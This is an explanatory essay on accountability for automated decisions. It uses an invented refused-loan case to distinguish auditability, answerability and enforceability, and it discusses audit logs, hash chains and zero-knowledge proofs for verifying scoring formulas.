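# Auditability, answerability and enforceability: three parts of accountability for AI systems

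## What is accountability when a decision is automated?

Accountability is a relation between two parties. One has to explain and justify its conduct, and the other can question it, judge it and expose it to consequences. A minister is accountable to parliament in this sense, and a surgeon to a disciplinary tribunal. The word is now common in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because banks, employers and public agencies use software to score, rank or reject applicants. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a set of AI principles. Its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* states that those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning, according to their roles, but does not specify to whom.

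### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a definition of accountability in which this second party is central. He was writing about the institutions of the European Union. He complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a test for whether an official or agency was subject to accountability at all.

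Bovens calls the party whose conduct is in question the actor, and the party to whom it owes the account the forum. Either can be a single person or an organisation. A forum might be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. His definition has seven elements:

1. There is an actor, there is a forum, and the two stand in some relationship.
2. The actor has an obligation to come forward, and cannot simply offer whatever account it pleases.
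3. It must give an explanation (how or why something came about) and a justification (why that was acceptable under some standard).
4. The account concerns the actor's own conduct.
5. The forum can put questions.
6. It can also reach a verdict.
7. Consequences may follow for the actor.

The process has three stages, which Bovens calls informing, debating and judging. Suppose a bank loan officer turns down an application and the customer complains to the branch manager. The officer hands over the file and gives reasons (informing). The manager asks why six months of overtime did not count as income, and the officer replies (debating). The manager then upholds or reverses the refusal, and may mention the matter in the officer's next appraisal (judging).

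Bovens chose the loose word "consequences" carefully, though scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability needs to include consequences. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but they often secure redress (compensation or correction for the person harmed). A forum may also approve of what it finds. A different body can act on the forum's judgment, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

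Accountability happens after the fact. Asking the public for its views before an agency adopts a policy is consultation, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability because nobody has yet done anything to justify. Still, officials who expect a hostile forum tend to adjust their plans beforehand.

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. Bovens follows the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in tracing it to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to provide a count of their possessions, which royal agents entered in the Domesday Books. By the early twelfth century the crown was auditing centrally and taking accounts twice a year. Subjects then answered to their sovereign, but in modern usage those in authority answer to citizens, and for far more than money. French, German and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent that separates accountability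 from responsibility, which may be one reason international documents blur the two.

Dubnick himself later found the definition too narrow. O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) objected that the forum captures only part of how people hold one another to account, and added two other settings, the "agora" and the "bazaar", the latter rooted in everyday exchange. They are probably right about social life in general, but the narrow definition works better for finding out whether a particular person can get an answer from a particular organisation, because one can check its elements one at a time.

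Those elements can also apply outside the state. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) applied the definition to AI in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. In their example, a developer gives a regulator information about its system, and the regulator imposes a penalty or requires a design change.

### Transparency, responsibility and good conduct

A bank that published every rule of its lending software would be transparent, but a customer it turned down could still have nobody to question. Bovens therefore treats open information as a prerequisite of accountability. It gives forums material to examine but does not oblige any of them to examine it.

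Disclosing a system's rule and code can also fail to show how a decision was made. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of a lottery. The rule, to pick one entry at random, is easy to understand and to program. But an operator can, with little effort, run a correct program millions of times and announce only the draw whose winner it prefers. Reading the code would not reveal this. Detecting it would require trustworthy records of what the operator did, and in Kroll's view even records achieve little if nobody examines or acts on them.

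Moral responsibility differs from accountability because a person may owe it to no one in particular. Kroll gives the example of a judge, who has a duty to instruct the jury before it deliberates. The duty alone does not make the judge answerable to any specific body, although a higher court might later review a failure to perform it. Similarly, a programmer may be to blame for careless work that no one will ever ask about. Liability differs from both because it starts from the person who suffered harm and concerns what someone owes them.

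Kroll argues that only an agent capable of bearing responsibility can be the actor who answers, which includes companies as well as people. The records describe the software, but the software can't be the actor. A scoring program may print reasons beside each score, but it has no conduct to defend and nothing to lose, so the people and organisations behind it have to give the account.

"Accountability" can also be a term of praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a mechanism, the actor–forum relation, from accountability as a virtue, where calling an organisation accountable means that it behaves openly, fairly and responsively. A company may have this virtue even if no forum can call it to account. The second use is popular with politicians. Dubnick counted between 50 and 70 bills with "accountability" in the title in each two-year term of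 the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, including a Syria Accountability Act and a Polluter Accountability Act. Most hardly used the word after the title. Cobbe and colleagues see a similar habit in technical work on "Accountable AI", which tends to treat accountability as a feature that engineers can build into a product.

### What automation changes

The loan officer had weighed the application personally and could say why it failed. When software makes the decision, that work is spread across several organisations. Cobbe and colleagues call this an algorithmic supply chain, a set of organisations that are linked by flows of data and together produce what a system does. Four roles matter most for a decision about an individual. A data supplier collects and sells records. A model developer trains a model, the component that turns input into a prediction or text. A provider develops a complete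 AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, such as a bank or an employer, uses the system in its own work. Organisations nearer the source of the data and models are "upstream" of those nearer the final decision.

These chains now form a large network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, to map the relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to the businesses that use finished products. Many of these organisations hold several roles at once. The map is densest around large model companies because the search began from 36 of them. It also misses private deals, so a small lender's contract with a scoring company might never appear in it.

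The organisations in a chain often know little about one another. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. With language models, for example, each company in the chain can add standing instructions that change how the model behaves, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only the instructions it wrote itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, but also that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only once the parts work together.

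The other change is that no person may have considered the individual case. The provider decided months earlier how much weight each kind of record should carry, and the bank decided which scores to reject. The system then applies those settings to an application and refuses it. Nobody weighed this applicant's overtime against their debts, so the conduct to be justified is a series of earlier, general choices: to buy the system, to feed it certain data, and to let it decide alone. Banks seem to expect more of this. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reported research in which 76% of banks expected autonomous AI, although the software companies SAS and Microsoft, which have an interest in the result, were partners in the work.

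### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed courier applies online to a bank for a loan of €12,000 to replace her van, and gives the bank access to her account statements. The bank, which is the deployer, passes her details to the provider, a company that sells a credit-scoring system under its own name. The system combines a payment history from a data supplier with a summary of her statements from a language model, which another company developed and the provider uses over the internet. The system returns a score of 540 out of 1,000. The bank's software rejects anything below 600, and within a minute the bank notifies her that her score was too low. No employee of any of the four companies has looked at her application.

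The refusal may be sound. It may also result from a missed rent payment that the data supplier recorded against the wrong person, earnings that the language model labelled as gifts, a heavy penalty that the provider attached to irregular income, or the bank's choice of 600 as the cutoff. She receives the same message in every case. The table lists who might have to account for what, but whether each one does depends on the law and the contracts in force.

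| Who might owe an account | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|
| The bank (deployer) | The applicant, a banking regulator, a court | Its decision to rely on the system, the cut-off of 600, the lack of human review |
| The scoring company (provider) | The bank, a data protection authority, perhaps the applicant | Which data the score uses, how the system weighs them, how well it predicts default |
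| The model developer | The scoring company, a regulator with powers over AI models | How it tested the model, which errors it knows of, what it changed and when |
| The data supplier | The applicant, the scoring company, a data protection authority | Where the record came from, whether it is correct, whether it is hers |

The forums in the middle column would ask for different things. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A court applies legal standards, an auditor or inspector applies prescribed norms, and elected politicians, professional bodies and interest groups use other criteria. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about algorithms, also notes that forums may need different information. Kroll shows how widely the questions can vary within credit scoring. One forum might ask whether the score reflects the borrower's risk of default, another whether it works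 properly when loan officers and applicants use it, and a third whether lending on this basis is unfair to disadvantaged groups, which a good answer about default risk would not settle.

The applicant has the weakest position of any forum in the table. She has dealt only with the bank and may not know that the other three companies exist. Her rights vary from place to place. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show them all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct inaccuracies. When a lender turns down a borrower after checking rental history, the borrower's rights also depend on how the lender obtained that history, according to *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026).

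A real dispute in Germany followed much the same pattern and reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

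The German judges saw that if only the lender "decided", OQ could not get the fuller information that EU data protection law attaches to automated decisions. SCHUFA would not owe it to OQ, and the lender did not have it. They had also found that a low score led a bank to refuse in almost all cases. In December 2023, more than five years after OQ's complaint, the CJEU held that producing such a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In Bovens's terms, the court moved an obligation to the actor that held the information. OQ faced a lender and an agency that calculated its own scores, while the courier also has a model developer and a data supplier behind her score.

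Whether anyone can be held to account for her refusal depends on auditability, answerability and enforceability. Auditability is the degree to which records, access and design allow an independent party to examine a system and how people built and used it. Answerability is the duty of an identified actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that has the right to question it. Enforceability is the practical possibility of imposing consequences or securing a remedy when someone breaches a duty.

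## How do auditability, answerability and enforceability differ?

Auditability is a property of a system and its records. Answerability is a relation between two parties, and enforceability is a property of a duty that an institution has the power to back. Because they belong to different things, one can change without the others changing. If the scoring company deleted its old records, the bank would still owe the courier the same explanation, though it might no longer be able to give it.

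### What each notion applies to

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes an audit, which is an event, from auditability, which is whatever makes an audit worthwhile. This includes the design of the system, the processes around it, and data and decisions that an examiner can find, access and trace. A system can be auditable without having been audited, just as a company's accounts may be in order in a year when no accountant opens them. A company can also hire an auditor for a system that has left almost no records, but the auditor will have little to examine.

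In the courier's case, auditability depends on whether the bank kept the details it sent to the scoring company, whether anyone can tell which version of the scoring formula ran that day, and whether the language model's summary of her statements still exists. It also depends on who is allowed to see these records, which is partly a matter of contracts and law. A complete log is of no use to an outside examiner if the scoring company can lawfully withhold it. Auditability also comes in degrees, since the bank might be able to reproduce her score but have no way to find out why the model labelled some of her earnings as gifts.

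Answerability holds between a particular actor and a particular forum, about a particular matter, so a bank can be answerable to one forum and not to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the courier's bank might explain its whole scoring policy to the banking regulator every year but owe the courier only a one-line notice.

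The duty covers both explanation and justification. "Irregular income lowered your score" explains the refusal, but it does not justify holding irregular income against the courier, who has always paid her rent. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to argue, for example, that borrowers with irregular income default more often and that it is fair to assess her on that basis.

Some authors attribute answerability to the AI system itself. *Being Accountable is Smart* (2024), a paper on AI in power grids, repeats a definition from earlier literature in which answerability means designing a process or system so that people can clarify an action, which is closer to auditability. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI as the party that ought to answer, complaining that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss anything with it, let alone sanction it. As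 Lechterman recounts, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued that an AI can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it.

But if software cannot be the actor, as Kroll argues, deleting the scoring system penalises only its owner. The courier would still need someone at the bank with the authority to defend or withdraw the refusal.

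Enforceability is a property of individual duties, so one organisation can have both enforceable and unenforceable ones. The bank may have a legal duty to correct false data, which a court can enforce, and a slogan about treating every customer as an individual, which a court can do very little with. Many statements of AI ethics resemble the slogan. The Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, requires that AI systems respect people's autonomy, but Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, point out that it neither defines autonomy more precisely nor contains any mechanism for enforcing its principles.

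Consequences can be sanctions or redress, and a duty may carry one without the other. If the regulator fines the bank, the money normally goes to the state and the courier still has no van. If the bank quietly approves her loan after a complaint, she gets redress, but the bank has lost almost nothing and may treat the next applicant the same way.

Auditability, answerability and enforceability all concern what could happen. Bovens makes this point about sanctions, counting the possibility of a sanction rather than its imposition. A duty can be enforceable even if no regulator has ever fined anyone for breaching it, just as a bank can be answerable for years to a forum that never asks it a question. But the possibility must be practical. A duty is not enforceable in this sense if a statute allows fines but no official has the staff or evidence to impose them.

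### Where the vocabulary comes from

The pairing of answerability with enforcement comes from political science. In 1999 Andreas Schedler divided the accountability of public officials into these two parts. Answerability was the obligation of officials to inform others about what they were doing and to explain and justify it. Enforcement was the capacity of "accounting agencies" to impose sanctions on power-holders who had violated their public duties. Goetz and Jenkins's encyclopaedia entry *Accountability* (2004) kept the division but called the second part "enforceability", meaning the punishment of poor or criminal performance. Writers on international development often add a third element, responsibility, meaning who has which duties.

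These schemes do not treat records separately. That was perhaps reasonable for officials, who can usually remember their decisions and answer questions about them, but nobody remembers deciding the courier's application. Guidance on AI has therefore made records a separate part of accountability. *Accountability in AI*, written for project teams by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Answerability requires an unbroken chain of human responsibility from design to outcome, which establishes who is accountable. Auditability covers how they are accountable, through records of where data came from, who took which decisions, and how the team built, tested and deployed the system.

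This division leaves out enforcement. The Alan Turing Institute describes "remedial accountability", but the remedy is an explanation. In its example, an unsuccessful job applicant suspects that a CV filter was biased, and the employer uses its logs to show her that the filter was fair. The example assumes that the filter was fair, so the employer has nothing to put right. The guidance also prioritises accountability before a system goes into use, whereas Bovens applies the word to accounts given afterwards.

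Of the AI schemes, *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a threefold division. Its three headings are responsibility (who is accountable to whom), auditability (accountable for what) and redressability (how to put things right). Redressability is narrower than enforceability because it covers remedies and compensation for people who were harmed, but not fines or bans. Xia and colleagues reviewed 64 academic and other sources, but they fixed the three headings before sorting the material, so the catalogue is not evidence that the literature divides naturally into three.

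None of these works divides accountability into auditability, answerability and enforceability. The three-part division combines Schedler's pair with auditability from the AI guidance. It is useful because each of the older schemes leaves out a way the courier can fail to get a result. Schedler's has no separate category for a bank that is willing to explain itself but has no records, and the Turing Institute's has none for a bank that explains its decisions fully but does not change them.

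The wording still varies a good deal. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" for the step at which an actor gives its reasons, while Bovens connects the word with the later step at which the forum questions them. It makes sense to include both steps, because a duty to answer would be weak if it ended before the questioning began.

### Is answerability the whole of accountability or a part?

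Some authors take answerability to be what accountability consists of. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define accountability as a relation of answerability and give it three necessary conditions:

- **Authority recognition.** Whoever delegates a task gives the actor authority to carry it out, and the actor accepts that it will have to account for how it does so. Otherwise any report it makes is a favour.
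- **Interrogation.** The actor is open to scrutiny from outside. Without this, accountability would collapse into moral responsibility, which a person can settle with their own conscience.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor and evaluate what the actor does, which restrains arbitrary use of the delegated power.

Enforcement appears elsewhere in their scheme, as one of four goals that accountability can serve, alongside compliance, reporting and oversight. They argue that a regime lacking one of the four is still a regime of accountability, though an incomplete "surrogate". Williams and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing existing taxonomies, and they find a need to explain or to give an account at the core of each. They argue that transparency, explainability and similar ideals remain aspirations until someone can call an organisation to account for falling short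 of them. They conclude that answerability makes the other ideals enforceable.

Novelli and colleagues disagree with Schedler partly over how broadly to define answerability. The relation they describe has seven features, including "implications", the formal or informal consequences of the forum's assessment. Together with the limitation of power, this feature brings much of what Schedler called enforcement under answerability.

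His narrower usage shows a gap in the argument of Williams and colleagues. Suppose the law obliges the bank to explain its refusals, the courier asks for an explanation, and the bank ignores her. She can call it to account again, but the bank can ignore her again. She needs a regulator or a court that can make it reply. Answerability can turn transparency into a working requirement only where someone has the power to compel an answer, and it is clearer to call that power enforceability.

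The broad usage has the advantage of treating the parts of accountability as a single relation of answerability, even when different bodies handle them. Novelli and colleagues observe that policymakers often concentrate on some of the four goals and leave the rest to other bodies. For example, a data protection authority may look after records while the civil courts handle compensation for the same refusal. Schedler's division works better, though, for finding out which part is missing in a given case.

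### Does accountability require sanctions?

Bovens agrees with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strøm that the possibility of sanctions is part of what accountability means. Without it, he argues, an actor is engaged only in the "non-committal provision of information". Some definitions require that sanctions be possible but not that the actor justify its conduct. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* starts from what it treats as a standard definition, under which those who hold power-wielders to account must have information available to them and be able to impose sanctions.

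Schedler's position on whether accountability requires punishment is less clear. *Accountability Keywords* (Fox, 2022), a working paper that sets out both sides, quotes him as writing that without some punishment for demonstrated abuses there is "no rule of law and no accountability". But Schedler also regarded information, justification and punishment as matters of degree, and accepted that there could still be acts of accountability when one or even two of them were missing.

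The opposing view is that questioning and judgement are enough for accountability. According to Fox, its supporters object that a definition that includes enforcement is hard to meet, and that having to answer can itself be a consequence. An afternoon of hostile questions, for example, is a consequence for a minister. Punishment can also discourage people from telling the truth, which is why some schemes for reducing medical errors encourage staff to admit honest mistakes without penalty. And no central government exists to impose sanctions on states, so a definition that required sanctions would leave little accountability between states to study.

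The ombudsman is a difficult case for the strict view. Suppose the courier complains to an ombudsman who can question the bank and publish a finding but cannot punish it. The bank sends its file, and the ombudsman finds that the missed rent payment belonged to someone else and recommends a new decision. It would be odd to say that no accountability has occurred. Bovens avoids this conclusion by speaking of "consequences" instead of sanctions, and even having to give an account in front of television cameras can count as one. His example of a harsher informal consequence is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption, whose public image and career were ruined by the bad publicity.

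This saves the definition but weakens it, because if publicity counts, almost any public questioning meets the condition, and the strict view differs from its rival only over private questioning. Enforceability needs a firmer test. If the courier's bank rejects the ombudsman's recommendation and nobody else takes the matter up, she has had an answer and a favourable judgement but no remedy. Where a regulator or a parliament regularly acts on such findings, the duty is enforceable, but the power to enforce it comes from that body.

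The power to punish without asking for an explanation is an equal problem for the view that answerability is enough for accountability. Novelli and colleagues quote a passage in which Kaler (2002) describes a "purely coercive" kind of accountability, where people sometimes call A accountable to B and mean only that B can punish A for misconduct. This kind can operate without any exchange of information, and Kaler thought it had, if anything, the stronger claim to be called accountability. The bank may have this power over the scoring company if their contract lets the bank leave at a month's notice. Leaving can cost the company a lot of money without the bank asking any questions, and neither the company nor the courier need learn what was wrong with the score.

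Fox gives two cases from public life. A court can convict a criminal defendant who declines to testify, though the defendant has an opportunity to answer and the court hears evidence first. Richard Nixon resigned the US presidency when Congress was about to charge him with abuses of power, and his successor then pardoned him, so he lost his office without answering for his conduct at a trial. Nixon's case is nearer to Kaler's pure coercion than the defendant's is, and Fox calls Nixon's case partial accountability.

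South Africa shows the opposite pattern. People who had violated human rights under apartheid received amnesty in exchange for credible public confessions, so they answered for their actions without being punished. But amnesty is worth having only to someone who could otherwise be prosecuted, and people confessed because doing so let them avoid punishment. The case therefore gives less support than it first seems to for the idea that answerability can work without the power to punish.

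Answering and punishment can each occur without the other, and a definition that treats either as sufficient will accept cases that most people would find defective. Bovens's condition seems worth keeping for accountability as a whole, since without it an organisation could meet the definition just by giving answers. But an answer is useful even if nobody ever sanctions the bank, because the courier who learns that the rent payment was someone else's can tell the data supplier or another lender.

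### Eight versions of the refused loan

Suppose the refusal does rest on this mistake. The data supplier attached another person's missed rent payment to the courier's file, and without it she would have scored 640, above the cut-off of 600. Suppose also that the bank has a duty not to refuse loans because of false records.

In the table, "auditable" means an independent examiner could trace the score back to the rent record. "Answerable" means the bank has to explain the refusal to her and justify it. "Enforceable" means a court or regulator can in practice act on a breach of the duty about false records, by ordering a new decision or compensation, or by fining the bank.

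| Auditable | Answerable | Enforceable | What the courier can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The reason for the refusal, a chance to show that the payment was not hers, and a new decision or compensation even if the bank resists |
| Yes | Yes | No | The reason, which she can have someone check, and a new decision only if the bank agrees to one |
| Yes | No | Yes | No reasons from the bank. If she sues or complains, an expert can find the error in the records and a court or regulator can order a new decision, but the bank never has to defend letting a score decide alone |
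| Yes | No | No | Nothing directly, although a researcher or journalist with access might find the error and publish it |
| No | Yes | Yes | A reply about lending policy in general, because nobody can reconstruct her score. A court could help her but has little evidence of the false record, unless the law makes the bank prove that its data were right |
| No | Yes | No | The same general reply, which she can neither check nor take any further |
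| No | No | Yes | A right to sue, with no reasons and no records to build a case on. She wins only if proof turns up elsewhere |
| No | No | No | The message that her score was too low. She can try another lender, which may buy the same record |

Records and reasons can help her more than a court would. She can learn from them what to correct, and a bank that wants her business may well reconsider even if she has no way to force it to. If she had a court but no records or reasons, she wouldn't know that a rent payment is the problem. But she does need a means of enforcement if the bank understands its mistake and would rather not reopen the file.

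She has no right to the loan in any of the eight cases. If she really had missed the payment, she would still have been refused under the fullest accountability, but she could have understood and tested the refusal.

The yes-or-no columns are a simplification, since all three qualities come in degrees and the same bank can fall in different rows for different forums. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA began near the third row, because records and courts were in place but the agency had not given her a full answer. The ruling in her case changed the answerability column without creating new records or a new court.

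### Which notion depends on which?

Enforceability requires a duty and someone who bears it. A regulator can fine the companies in a supply chain, for example, but not the supply chain itself. Enforceability can exist without answerability, however, because the duty need not be a duty to explain. A law could require the bank to compensate anyone it refuses because of another person's record, whatever its reasons, and a court could apply that law even if the bank said nothing.

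Answerability does not logically require auditability. It requires a duty to answer and a forum with a right to ask, and a loan officer can meet that duty from memory. Bovens's definition of accountability has seven elements, and none of them requires that the forum can check what it hears. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, also describes accountability as related to auditability but different from it, and its six main themes include sanctions but not auditability. This seems right as a matter of definition, and the Turing Institute's scheme, which makes auditability half of accountability, is better read as practical advice.

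In practice, answerability still depends heavily on auditability, and automation increases that dependence. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) describes auditability as necessary but not sufficient for the responsible use of an AI system. A branch manager who doubts a loan officer's explanation for a refusal can question the officer again and look for contradictions. When software has produced the refusal, the bank's staff know only what they can find in the records. Without records, the courier can't tell an honest reconstruction of the decision from a convenient one.

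Answerability does not logically depend on enforceability, though it may in practice. A duty can exist even if nobody can enforce it, and people do answer to forums they have no reason to fear. The authority recognition that Novelli and colleagues require means accepting that the forum has a right to ask, which is different from fearing it. In practice, this acceptance probably holds when answers are easy to give and weakens when they are embarrassing or expensive, as when a full answer would reveal a trade secret or invite a hundred similar complaints.

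Auditability does not logically depend on answerability or enforceability, since a company could keep perfect records that nobody has a right to ask about. But records cost money and can become evidence against the company, so it has little reason to keep good ones unless someone can demand them. A regulator needs records to prove most breaches, and enforceable duties to get those records, but it can prove a failure to keep records by asking for them. An inspector would need a detailed file to prove that the bank relied on a false rent payment, but asking for the courier's file and receiving nothing is enough to prove that the bank failed to keep one.

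## What must be recorded and opened for an AI system to be auditable?

To reconstruct how the courier's application was refused, an examiner would need records going back to when the scoring company and the bank made their choices about the system, long before she applied. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that organisations keep records of this whole process, from the decision to commission a system to any later investigation of it. They call a process with such records reviewable.

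The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and made the decision personally. They do not usually ask whether the decision was right. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a similar review can work for software without an explanation of the model's inner workings. A reviewer who finds another person's missed rent payment in the courier's file can fault the refusal without understanding the scoring formula.

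Records may be missing because the people who build and run a system do not think to keep them, which the same paper calls "unwitting opacity". But it advises against recording everything, since an inspector with ten million lines of log may struggle to find the few that matter. The records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the forum that is likely to ask for them.

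Traceability is a related idea whose meaning varies. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines it as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between items such as requirements and tests. A link from the cut-off of 600 to the form on which a manager approved it would satisfy this definition, even if the form gave no reason. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which the records must show how people created the system and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. The bank would then have to show why it chose 600 and not 550. Kroll's definition is more useful for accountability, because a forum needs the reasons as well as the links to decide whether the choice was justified.

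### What the records have to cover

The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996, less than a minute after launch. Kroll recounts that its engineers had left a software routine running after lift-off in case of a brief delay, although the rocket needed it only on the ground. The routine crashed when a number became too large for the space allotted to it, and the failure spread to the guidance system. The board of inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed or understood the decision to leave the routine running. So that an examiner can review the bank's design decisions, its file should state what the scoring system is for, which alternatives the bank considered and why it chose its cut-off. A score designed for phone contracts may be a poor guide to van loans, but an examiner can notice the mismatch only if the file states the intended use.

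Data provenance is the history of a piece of data, including who collected it, how it changed hands and how it was processed. In the courier's case, the most important detail is how the data supplier matched a rent payment to her name. Provenance also covers the data used to build the model and the developers' choice of proxies for things they could not measure. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of using school grades as a proxy for a student's success. A credit score depends on how developers define default, such as three missed payments in a year, and a different definition would produce different scores. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that people in the industry often regard this documentation as time-consuming and optional, because developers move fast and work on several projects at once.

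An examiner also has to know which version of each part of the system was running. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use, which standing instructions and settings it had, and who approved its release. In many organisations these details are scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and email threads. The paper proposes an audit trail, a single chronological record of technical events and human decisions.

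Event logs are the part of this trail that records what the system did and when, such as the data it received and the result it gave. They need to capture what happens in practice, including human intervention, because practice often differs from the written procedure. If the bank claims that an employee checks every refusal, the log should record who did each check, how long it took and any change to the result. A thousand checks of four seconds each, with no refusal overturned, would suggest that the software decides alone.

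Finally, an examiner should be able to rerun the decision with the same inputs, versions and settings. This tests whether the records are complete, because a missing item will often change the result. The examiner can also change one input to see its effect. If removing the rent payment raises the score from 540 to 640, the payment made the difference between refusal and approval.

### A log entry for the refused loan

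The entry below is invented, but its fields broadly follow the scheme that Ojewale and colleagues propose.

| Field | Entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | Loan decision 48213, 9 March 2026, 14:02:31 | When did the system decide? |
| Employee involved | None | Did anyone consider the application? |
| Payment history | Data supplier's record R-5531, received 14:02:09 | Which outside record did the score use? |
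| Statement summary | Language model version 3.1, instructions version 12, output in file S-48213 | What did the model make of her statements? |
| Score | 540, from scoring formula version 4.2 | Which formula produced the score? |
| Cut-off | 600, approval by head of consumer lending, 12 January 2026 | Who set the threshold, and when? |
| Result | Refusal, notice sent 14:02:40 | What did the bank tell her, and when? |
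| Previous entry's hash | 9f3c…a1 | Does this entry still follow the one before? |
| This entry's hash | b71e…4d | Has anyone altered this entry? |

With this entry, an examiner could ask the data supplier directly whose rent payment appears in record R-5531. The entry cannot show whether the payment was hers; the examiner would need the supplier's files for that. It also cannot show whether the language model summarised her statements correctly, but the examiner could check by comparing file S-48213 with the statements. If the reasons for penalising irregular income or for choosing 600 were recorded, they will be in the design documents.

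More broadly, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another. The courier's file contains both a missed payment and irregular earnings, and only a rerun could separate their effects.

Logs are ordinary files, so people can alter them. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll and colleagues, notes that intruders commonly rewrite logs to hide what they did, and an organisation could do the same to its own. The last two rows of the table guard against this with hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Even a tiny change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data that give the same one. Each entry's hash covers its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If the bank later changed 540 to 440, the stored hash would no longer match, and replacing that hash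 would break the link to the next entry.

But the bank controls the whole file, so it could also recalculate every later hash. To rule this out, it has to periodically give the newest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. A chain of hashes can't show that an entry was false when the bank wrote it, or that the bank never recorded an event.

### Proving which formula produced the score

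Suppose the scoring company keeps its formula secret because competitors could copy it and applicants could game it. The courier might suspect that the company changed the formula after she complained, or used a different one for her. *Accountable Algorithms* describes a cryptographic method for ruling out both possibilities without revealing the formula.

The method relies on two tools, cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. For a commitment, the company runs the formula through a procedure that produces a short string and a key to open it. The string reveals nothing about the formula, but the company cannot later open it to show a different one. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. In many modern versions, a computer breaks the calculation into small arithmetic steps and produces a proof that they all fit together.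 Anyone can check this proof, and the chance that a false one passes is negligible.

Write *f* for the formula, *x* for the courier's data and *y* for her score. The method then runs as follows:

1. Before she applies, the company commits to *f* and publishes the commitment, A, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When she applies, it commits to *x* and *y*, which gives two more commitments, B and C.
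3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that *y* = *f*(*x*), meaning that the formula in A, applied to the data in B, gives the score in C.
4. Anyone who has A, B, C and the proof can check it without seeing the formula, the data or the score.
5. If she disputes the result, a court can order the company to open the commitments and can confirm that the contents match.

A valid proof shows that the company fixed the formula before it saw her application and that the formula produces her score. If every applicant's proof refers to the same A, the company used one formula for all of them. The company can also prove selected facts about the formula, such as that her score would have been the same if she were a man. But a formula that ignores sex can still penalise a type of work that mostly women do.

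The method does not show whether the formula is fair or lawful. A formula that subtracted 100 points from everyone in one postal district would pass, provided the company had committed to it beforehand. False data would pass too, since the proof would still be valid if *x* included the other person's missed payment. The courier could discover the mistake if the company gave her the key to B, which it could do without revealing the formula.

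The company might also destroy an opening key. A court would then know that the company had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, and *Accountable Algorithms* suggests that an authority could punish the company and assume the worst about the missing contents. Producing a proof also takes more work as the calculation grows, so the method suits a formula with a few dozen factors much better than a large language model. In the courier's case, the company could treat the model's summary of her statements as part of *x*, but the proof would then not cover how the model produced the summary.

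### What an examiner is allowed to see

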